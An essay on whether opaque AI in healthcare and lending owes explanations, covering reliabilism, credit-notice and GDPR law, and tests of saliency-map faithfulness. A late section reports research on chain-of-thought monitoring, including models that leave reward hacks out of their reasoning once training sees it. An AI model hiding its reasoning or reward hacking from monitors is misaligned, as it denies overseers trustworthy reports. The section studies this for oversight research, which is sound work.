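In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's output without an explanation of it. Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time, a doctor has good grounds to believe its latest dose is right. Philosophers call this position computational reliabilism.

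A high test score is only part of what makes a system reliable in this sense. The table lists the kinds of evidence that count, each with an example question about a sepsis policy.

| Evidence | Question about a sepsis policy |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program find the right policy for a small problem with a known answer? |
| Validation | Do its predictions match what happened to real patients? |
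| Robustness analysis | Would the doses change if the developers used 700 groups of patients instead of 750? |
| Past use | How have similar systems performed in hospitals? |
| Expert knowledge | Do specialists agree that the inputs are a sound basis for choosing a dose? |

Expert knowledge can rule out a system that does well in tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of software that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Such software would not count as reliable even if it were accurate on its test data, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

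Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot remove the need for trust. If a second algorithm explains the first, a doctor needs some reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to methods that imitate a policy, but not to readable policies or direct tests. Durán and Jongsma would still include transparency among the kinds of evidence for reliability, and in one passage they call it necessary. Véliz and colleagues point out that calling it necessary is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's main claim, that reliability doesn't require transparency.

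Believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. If the predicted risk were high, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could believe the prediction and say that they were putting safety first.

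This separation is harder to maintain for a policy, because it recommends an action and its reward contains a judgement about what matters. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival at 90 days. A patient might care more about avoiding pain or long-term disability, and evidence that the policy increases survival would not show that it recommends the right treatment for that patient. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should offer a ranked list of suitable treatments, along with their risks, so that doctors and patients can choose. Véliz and colleagues reply that if the system is opaque, doctors and patients have little chance of discovering which values influenced its recommendations.

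### Can doctors explain themselves any better?

People also make decisions for reasons they cannot fully state. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to get worse, and a trader may sell because the market feels wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold software to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to criticise it:

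1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI.

Psychologists have found good evidence that people's explanations can be unreliable. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Without telling them, the experimenter then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. In finance, Paul O'Brien argued in a 2021 comment on the website of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, that nobody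 can verify whether a person's explanation of a decision is accurate.

Peters accepts that people often misreport their reasons, but argues that giving a reason can change what they do next. A doctor who has told colleagues why a patient needs a vasopressor has made a kind of commitment, which gives the doctor a motive to treat the next such patient consistently. A program that generates explanations for a neural network does not make the network's behavior match them. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes people more transparent than AI.

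People can also use what they know about one another to understand human decisions. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that knowledge of social norms helps, even when the person deciding gives no reasons. A senior doctor who was once nervous about missing something can often guess why a junior one ordered too many tests.

Hill objects to the second premise. Human judgement is opaque, but it works much the same way in everyone, and people have long experience of its faults. Neural networks differ from one another and can fail in ways that no person would. A tired radiologist might miss signs of COVID-19, but would never diagnose it from the marker that distinguishes the left side of the body from the right. Hill therefore thinks it is reasonable to demand more transparency from AI than from people. But extensive testing might also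 uncover such failures, so Hill's argument does not show that every system has to give reasons.

In one respect, a neural network is easier to test than a doctor. An engineer can give it the same patient's data a thousand times, changing only the blood result, and record every output. Nobody can test a doctor this way, because the doctor would remember the patient.

Another reply is that doctors have to answer for their decisions. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already take responsibility for using machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. But a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret, whereas a policy recommends a dose directly. A doctor who accepts that dose without knowing the reason for it contributes much less to the decision than one who interprets a scan.

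### Accurate advice and better care

Even a very accurate system helps patients only if doctors use it well. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that London overlooks this, and that a less accurate system that doctors can understand can therefore do more good. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

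An invented example shows how the argument could work. Doctors alone choose the right treatment for 70 per cent of patients. An opaque system is right for 90 per cent and a readable one for 85 per cent. The doctors follow the opaque system for a random 30 per cent of patients and the readable one for 80 per cent, and otherwise use their own judgement:

Opaque: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76 per cent right

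Readable: 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70 = 82 per cent right

The opaque system would match the readable one only if doctors followed it for 60 per cent of patients. The readable system could do better if it helped doctors recognise its mistakes, or worse if its clear reasons persuaded them to accept bad advice.

Accuracy may also matter less for some uses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. Even if doctors' preference for readable systems is a prejudice, developers have a reason to respect it, since a system can't help anyone if doctors refuse to use it.

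London has a partial answer to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument, because the proposed trials would measure what happens to patients. If doctors in the trials used the system as they would in practice, the results would reflect any tendency to ignore it or trust it too much. Their argument is therefore strongest against anyone who would approve a system on its accuracy alone.

Buijsman argues that explanations can also improve results in ways that a test at launch would miss. A patient who thinks a decision was wrong needs to know the reasoning to challenge it, and developers who know why a system failed may find it easier to prevent the same mistake. But Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these disadvantages, its results give no reason to reject it. An objection would then have to rest on what people are owed, such as a say in decisions about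 their own lives.

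## The view that patients and borrowers are owed reasons

Some philosophers and lawmakers think patients and borrowers are owed an explanation of decisions about them because they have to live with those decisions, even if the explanation makes nobody healthier or richer. They would still want a hospital to give its reasons if a trial showed that its opaque sepsis policy saved lives, and a bank to give its reasons if its records showed that its opaque credit model made fewer mistakes than loan officers do.

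### Grounds for the claim

In medicine, the oldest ground for this view is consent. A competent adult may refuse a treatment that would help, so doctors ask for consent out of respect for the patient's authority over their own body, not only because it leads to better results. To consent, the patient needs to know what the treatment is for, what the alternatives are and what could go wrong. A doctor can often explain all this without knowing why a policy picked the treatment, just as patients agreed to take aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. The policy's reasons matter more when its reward leaves out something the patient cares about, such as tiredness in arthritis. Consent supports a right to reasons less strongly in intensive care, where many patients are unconscious and doses change every few hours.

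Reasons also help people find errors. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) imagine a patient who learns that a diagnosis depends heavily on a test they know they never had. Sometimes a general description of the method is enough to reveal an error. The Australian government used software that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Seasonal workers therefore seemed to have earned money in fortnights when they earned almost nothing, and many received debt notices by mistake. As Vredenburgh points out in *The Right to Explanation*, once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the software had handled their own case.

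Even a decision based on correct facts can be unfair, and people need grounds to contest it. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same score would not have known they had a case. They would have needed the employer's justification for using the test, which a list of the inputs that influenced the decision does not include.

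Finally, people need reasons in order to plan. Someone who hopes to get a mortgage in two years can start preparing now if they know what lenders look for. Vredenburgh thinks this planning requires knowing the lender's rules and what generally leads borrowers to repay, not the history of one past decision.

Vredenburgh uses the term "informed self-advocacy" for correcting, contesting and planning, along with having a say in the rules themselves. She illustrates its absence with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He can't obey rules he doesn't know or answer an accusation he hasn't heard. He could make the same complaint even if the court convicted only guilty people.

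Vredenburgh argues that this interest supports a right only against institutions that hold power over people who can't reasonably avoid them, and only if providing explanations is a tolerable burden. The second condition is harder to meet, because most people could not use a detailed explanation of a neural network, and a simple one may be false. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give the general rules that their systems roughly follow, and provide free experts, like welfare caseworkers, to help people use them. When a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply.

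Vredenburgh would accept rules taken from a simplified copy of a neural network, a practice Rudin rejects. Since Vredenburgh also considers false explanations useless or harmful, this proposal works only if the copies are accurate enough.

### What patients want to know

Existing explanation methods may not give patients the reasons they want. Ploug and Holm describe three motives for asking for an explanation. Some patients are about to make a serious decision and want to know how certain the diagnosis is. Some expected a different diagnosis and want to know why the doctor ruled it out. Others suspect that something is wrong, perhaps because the developer has a commercial interest or because they have heard that AI diagnostic systems can be racially biased.

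A list of the inputs that influenced a network's diagnosis doesn't satisfy patients who want reasons for it. A patient who wants certainty needs to know how accurate the system is and why the doctor followed its advice. A surprised patient needs a comparison between the diagnosis they received and the one they expected, and a suspicious patient may need to know who built the system and how they tested it. The list also simplifies how the system reached its diagnosis, and the doctor simplifies it again for the patient.

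Ploug and Holm go too far in saying that most current methods describe a system in general terms and cannot compare alternatives. LIME and Shapley values can explain a single output, and the method of van der Waa and colleagues compares a policy with the user's own plan. But none of these methods can explain why a patient's doctor agreed with the software.

### Credit notices in the United States

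The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. According to *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that turns down an application must, within 30 days, either send the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell them how to ask for them. Existing borrowers have the same right, because the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) counts them as applicants and treats an unfavourable change to an account as "adverse action" unless it affects nearly all accounts of that type. Lenders need not send a notice when they act because a customer is behind on payments on that account. Businesses can also ask for reasons, though larger ones must do so in writing.

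A lender can't simply say that an applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. It must give its principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually scored, even strange ones such as the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough, and the lender can keep its formula, weights and pass mark secret.

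The CFPB later issued two circulars applying these rules to complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they used models they did not understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not just tick the closest reason on a sample form. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's clearest guidance on how the rules apply to lenders that use neural networks, but it did not exempt those lenders. The circulars had imposed no legal duties of their own, and the regulation still requires accurate reasons.

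### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes the legal controversy over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

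*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation she was owed must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that it need not disclose the algorithm. The court suggested that an agency might tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

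If the agency believes the information includes a trade secret, it must go to an authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's claim, as MLex reported in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

This GDPR right covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using certain high-risk systems. Someone who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those used to assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 has no trade secret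 exception of its own, but it allows other laws to restrict the right, which does not include seeing the model.

It is debatable when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 in the case of credit scoring. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III and leaves other dates unchanged. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it should have applied since the act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

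### A lower credit limit

An invented example shows what these rules would require of an agent. A bank's agent reviews each credit card every month and can raise, lower or keep the limit. Its reward is the bank's profit. One customer has a limit of $10,000, owes $6,000 and has never missed a payment. The agent's Q-values are estimates of long-run profit, which the bank has split into parts:

| Component | Keep $10,000 | Lower to $7,000 | Difference |
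|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and fees | $900 | $780 | −$120 |
| Expected losses from unpaid debt | −$400 | −$270 | +$130 |
| Cost of keeping credit available | −$80 | −$60 | +$20 |
| Long-run profit | $420 | $450 | +$30 |

The agent lowers the customer's credit limit for an expected gain of $30, and the bank's notice gives the reason as "high utilisation". Utilisation is the share of the limit that the customer is using, here 60 per cent.

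The bank can test whether this is true. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* lets lenders choose reasons by finding the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The bank could adapt this method by replacing one factor at a time with its average among customers who kept their limits. If the bank would lose $25 by lowering the limit at 35 per cent utilisation, instead of gaining $30, then utilisation made the difference and the notice is accurate. But if the gain only fell to $28, while removing two recent cash advances turned it into a loss, the notice would be false.

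Even an accurate notice citing high utilisation would leave out the bank's aim of maximising profit. The agent might let another customer with the same utilisation keep the full limit because it expects that customer to pay more interest, so high utilisation is a reason for the cut only in combination with that aim. The bank couldn't give the aim as its only reason either, because "we expected to earn more" doesn't identify anything in the customer's record.

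If the agent would have kept the limit for any debt below about $4,600, a true notice might read:

> We lowered your limit from $10,000 to $7,000, mainly because you were using 60 per cent of it. You have not missed a payment. We set limits to earn as much as we can over time, after losses from unpaid debts. If you had owed less than about $4,600 and nothing else had been different, we would have kept your limit.

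American law requires little more than the first sentence of this explanation. The last sentence gives the kind of information the EU court suggested.

A lender's reason may also be one that borrowers wouldn't expect. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting customers' credit because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. In its 2023 circular, the CFPB said that giving "purchasing history" as the reason in such a case would probably be too vague, and that the lender would have to give details such as the type of business.

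### Repeated decisions and trades

Lawmakers wrote these rules mostly for single decisions about a person, but an agent makes one decision after another. After the cut, the customer owes $6,000 on a limit of $7,000, so utilisation has risen to 86 per cent without any new spending. If the agent lowers the limit again next month, the bank could truthfully give "high utilisation" as the reason, even though the first cut caused it. The bank would have to send a second notice, but the American rules would not require it to explain how the first cut led to the second.

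The customer also can't predict from the notice what the agent will do next. If the customer pays the debt down to $4,000, the agent might still lower the limit, because the expected interest would no longer cover the cost of keeping the credit available. To plan ahead, the customer would need to know how the policy responds to a range of situations.

Patients get less from these laws than borrowers do. The GDPR right may not apply to a sepsis agent's recommendations if a doctor makes the final decision each time. Article 86 does not cover systems that count as high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices. A patient who wants reasons for a dose must therefore rely mainly on the doctor's duty to obtain consent.

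These laws apply even less to a trading agent, because it decides which shares to buy, not how to treat a person. An investor in the fund can't use any of them to demand the reason for a trade, and depends instead on contracts and the rules for financial firms. Vredenburgh's argument is weaker here too, since most investors can move their money elsewhere, although it would apply better to a worker whose employer chooses the pension fund.

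### Objections

*No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Even people who accept the right may doubt that notices giving reasons are much use, because such notices easily become formulaic. When Indiana automated its welfare applications in a pilot programme, people received denials that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. Caseworkers had once told applicants which document or signature was missing, but "now they don't have anyone to call", said a state senator quoted by Vredenburgh. American credit law allows similarly uninformative reasons, such as "length of residence".

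People may also game the reasons they receive. The customer in the example could move $2,000 to another bank's card just before the monthly review, which would lower their utilisation but not their debt. Vredenburgh replies that institutions should explain what causes good outcomes, so that people improve those things instead of the measurements. The bank could advise the customer to reduce their total debt, but this would only help if the agent's decisions depended on total debt.

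A right to contest decisions might serve people better than a right to reasons. Ploug and Holm think a suspicious patient may need a second opinion more than an explanation. Another doctor can examine the patient without knowing why the software recommended a treatment. A borrower has no equivalent, because anyone who reviews the decision will probably apply the bank's criteria, and the borrower can't dispute those without knowing what they are. Vredenburgh therefore treats the two rights as complementary, since people need reasons to tell whether they have grounds for an appeal, and can't use those reasons to overturn a decision unless an appeal is available.

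Appeals can also be slow. The Vienna court that heard the Dun & Bradstreet case referred it to the EU court in February 2022, and the answer took three years. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so most would benefit more from a clear explanation when the company first refuses them.

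## Do explanations report what moved the policy?

When a bank tells a customer that their credit limit fell because of high utilisation, or a hospital attributes a recommended dose to high lactate, the explanation may be wrong about why the agent acted. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually moved the policy, and many plausible explanations do not.

### How to test an explanation

The simplest test, like the one for the bank's credit notice, is to change the input the explanation cites and see whether the action changes. This test can mislead when either of two findings would be enough to trigger the action. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor whenever lactate is above 4 or blood pressure is below 60, and a patient meets both conditions. Changing either input alone to a normal value doesn't change the recommendation, even though the two findings together are the whole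 reason for it.

Researchers can also test an explanation method by replacing the network's weights with random numbers. If the explanations stay the same, they don't depend on what the network learned.

Researchers can also design a task in which the network has to rely on one known feature, then check whether the explanation method finds it. They know the right answer in advance, but the task is artificial.

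### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues scrambled the weights of several image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. Two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps throughout. Two others, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed the test because their maps changed. The plain gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers.

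Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image. They point out that if someone randomly reassigned the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations would not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis.

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the outline of a bird after much of the network had been randomized, even though the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the answer and which against. Integrated gradients and similar methods multiply the network's sensitivity by the image itself, so its outlines remain visible in the map. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp boundaries without a trained network, produced very similar pictures.

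A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the scrambling test's result depends on the images used. It instead used a test with several objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the object behind each network's answer was known. Guided Backprop passed this test by highlighting the correct object for each network. A method can therefore fail one test of faithfulness and pass another, and a hospital would need to test it on its own network and data.

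### Chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) put eight saliency methods through four tests on chest X-rays, and none passed all four. One test was whether the maps highlighted the abnormality radiologists had marked. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

| What marked the abnormality | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
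|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (Smooth Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The same average region for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Most of the methods did no better than highlighting the same region in every patient. For pneumonia, two methods produced maps that matched the radiologists' marks better when the network was untrained than when it was trained. XRAI, the best at locating disease, failed the scrambling test on both sets of X-rays. Guided Backprop passed it on both, although it had failed in 2018. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would, a standard that Adebayo and colleagues did not use.

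The location test measures whether a map is medically useful, not whether it is faithful. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right, so a faithful map of those networks would highlight the markers and score badly. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 GradCAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. This could mean either that the maps were unfaithful or that the network relied on the wrong parts of the scans.

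Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design. Even XRAI's maps for collapsed lungs had a similarity of only 0.64, where 1 means identical. But two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image, so faithful maps might differ too.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, came closer to a direct test with a commercial prototype. They altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts struggled to identify the altered ones. The system's accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, fell by 8.6 per cent, but its saliency maps did not change, so they gave radiologists no sign that something had moved the output.

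### Stories about agents

Those networks classify images. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested saliency maps on agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Forty offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, and researchers had checked only three by experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then trained agents on versions of two Atari games that let them rearrange the game itself and not just the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the gap, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the map should highlight the gap wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became more salient on the right and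 less salient on the left. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The maps therefore did not support the claim that the agent aims at gaps in general.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or repeatedly setting it to a random number. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, so the score did influence it. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, whether the agent played well or badly. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Someone studying the maps could have learned that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would ruin the agent's play.

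The researchers wrongly judged by eye that Amidar's enemies became more salient as they approached, which would fit an agent that responds to nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the saliency barely changed.

### Two readings of one blood pressure

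Attributions for a table of vital signs have a different weakness, which comes from inputs that overlap. Intensive care patients often have two blood pressure readings, one from a sensor in an artery and one from a cuff. In this invented example the two always agree, and both average 75 across all patients. The policy ignores the cuff and sets the vasopressor dose by

dose = 0.20 + 0.01 × (75 − arterial pressure)

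A patient whose readings are both 60 gets a dose of 0.35, which is 0.15 above the average of 0.20. Shapley values divide that 0.15 between the two readings, but the shares depend on whether the researcher fills in an unknown reading from all patients or only from those who match on the known one.

| Known readings | Filled in from all patients | Filled in from matching patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
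| Arterial only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cuff only | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The columns differ only in the third row. Patients whose cuff reading is 60 also have an arterial pressure of 60, so their average dose is 0.35. The shares come out as follows:

From all patients: arterial +0.15, cuff 0

From matching patients: arterial +0.075, cuff +0.075

Matching gives half the credit to a reading that the policy never uses. If the hospital recorded the same blood pressure in a third column, each column's share would shrink to 0.05, and blood pressure might drop off a short list of reasons just because the hospital had recorded it in three columns.

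Filling in from all patients looks better here, but it runs the policy on patients who don't exist, such as one with an arterial pressure of 75 and a cuff pressure of 60. Suppose another policy replaces the arterial pressure with 2 × arterial − cuff. Every patient whose two readings agree gets the same dose as before. Yet the shares become +0.30 for the arterial reading and −0.15 for the cuff, as if a low cuff pressure were a reason to give less of the drug.

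That strange result does describe the network. If the cuff slipped and read 90 while the arterial pressure stayed at 60, the original policy would still give 0.35, but the new one would give 0.65. Matching gives both policies the same shares, so it doesn't reveal this danger. A doctor who suspects a faulty reading therefore needs the shares calculated from all patients. The shares calculated from matching patients show which readings carry information about the dose. If a screen displays one set without naming the method, the doctor may mistake it for the other.

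### A copy that fails on rare patients

A readable copy of an opaque policy can be unfaithful even when it scores well. Saulières lists 17 works that copy policies into decision trees. Developers usually judge such a copy partly by how often it agrees with the original.

In a set of 10,000 invented patient records, 150 are from people with weak hearts. The network gives these 150 patients little fluid, but the tree gives them a lot. The two match for everyone else, so they agree in 98.5 per cent of cases. To correct the error, the tree would need a question about heart function, which could raise the agreement by at most 1.5 percentage points. An algorithm limited to 16 leaves may use its questions on something more common. A developer who checks 100 patients at random has a 22 per cent chance of seeing none with a weak heart.

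VIPER's weighting helps because it favours states where a mistake does more harm. If the gap in Q-values between the best and worst dose is 60 for patients with weak hearts and 4 for the others, the weighting raises the weak-heart patients' share of the training set from 1.5 to about 19 per cent. But the Q-values are the network's own, so the weighting, like HIGHLIGHTS' summaries, is only as reliable as they are.

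Software can compare the tree's recommended dose with the network's before showing the doctor anything, and catch any difference. This check misses a tree that recommends the same dose but relies on different inputs. To detect that, someone has to change the inputs and see whether the tree and the network still agree.

### Reasoning that an agent writes out

An agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning in text called a chain of thought. Unlike the rationale in Pei and colleagues' sepsis system, this text comes before the decision. The model takes the text as input as it continues, so the text can be part of the computation that leads to the action, though not necessarily all of it.

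Most research on these texts measures monitorability, which is how well a reader can work out particular things about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, since a reader might spot a harmful plan without learning every reason for it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes several tests in which researchers add an outside influence, such as a hint at an exam answer or a remembered fact about the user that could sway the advice. A second model then reads the reasoning, without the final answer, and tries to detect the influence. A hospital could test a sepsis agent in a similar way by adding a note that a senior doctor favours fluids, then checking whether the dose changes and whether the reasoning mentions the note.

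*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitoring the chain of thought works better than monitoring actions alone, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had earlier called this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity", and later findings support the claim that it is fragile.

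One danger is that models will need to write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it can reason without a chain of thought. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of the link with text prediction. Consistent with this, OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than earlier models, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

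Models may also get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. An earlier OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, measured this by giving 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. They complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, and in one small model reinforcement learning cut compliance more than tenfold. The later OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Control is an indirect measure of monitorability, and the relationship between the two varied with the instruction and the test across the 12 models in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. OpenAI acknowledges that its measures are imperfect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor.

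Training can also make a model leave things out of its reasoning. The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports on a small experimental run in which the training process could see the reasoning text. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, and signs of hacking in its solutions became more common. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. A bank that penalised a trading agent for suspicious reasoning might likewise get more innocent-looking reasoning and the same trades. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes a similar effect to rewards that fail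 to capture what the developer wanted.

Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability a model has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, which had become less monitorable for different reasons. However, text can predict a dose well without giving the true reason for it, so this training does not guarantee faithfulness.

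Hospitals and banks may not see a model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A doctor who gets a summary is reading a shortened version of a text that may already have been incomplete.

### What an explanation can settle

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. The same advice applies to attributions and copied trees, because they give an engineer a hypothesis to test, as saliency maps of chest X-rays did for DeGrave and colleagues. A risk manager could test Liu and Yang's account of the losing bet against Oracle by setting the market and size factors to their averages and running the agent again. If the agent still bet against Oracle, the account would be in serious doubt.

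A rerun shows only whether changing that input would have changed the action. It doesn't show how the network came to depend on the input, or whether it should. A few explanations, such as the path through a decision tree that itself sets the dose, or a decomposed Q-value, can show more because they are part of how the policy chooses.

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence that something influenced its action than that something didn't. If the sepsis agent writes that it favoured fluids because of the senior doctor's note, the doctor at the bedside has good reason to check the note. But the note may have changed the dose even if the reasoning never mentions it.

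## Do explanations help people judge an agent's advice?

A doctor may read a faithful explanation of an agent's advice and still make the wrong decision. Some experiments measure how useful people find an explanation, and others measure how closely people follow the agent's advice. Neither measure shows that explanations improve people's decisions. To decide better, people need appropriate reliance, which means following the agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

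Suppose a doctor alone would choose the right treatment for 70 of 100 patients and an agent would for 90, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 63 | 7 |
| Doctor wrong | 27 | 3 |

A doctor who always follows the agent treats 90 patients correctly. A doctor who follows it for the 27 patients where the agent is right and the doctor's own judgment is wrong, and overrules it for the 7 where the reverse is true, treats 97 correctly. An explanation that only makes doctors follow the agent more often can't get them past 90, and it would do harm if the agent were worse than the doctor.

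An experiment can measure appropriate reliance only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but tested only correct advice, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have looked like an improvement.

### Sepsis advice on a screen

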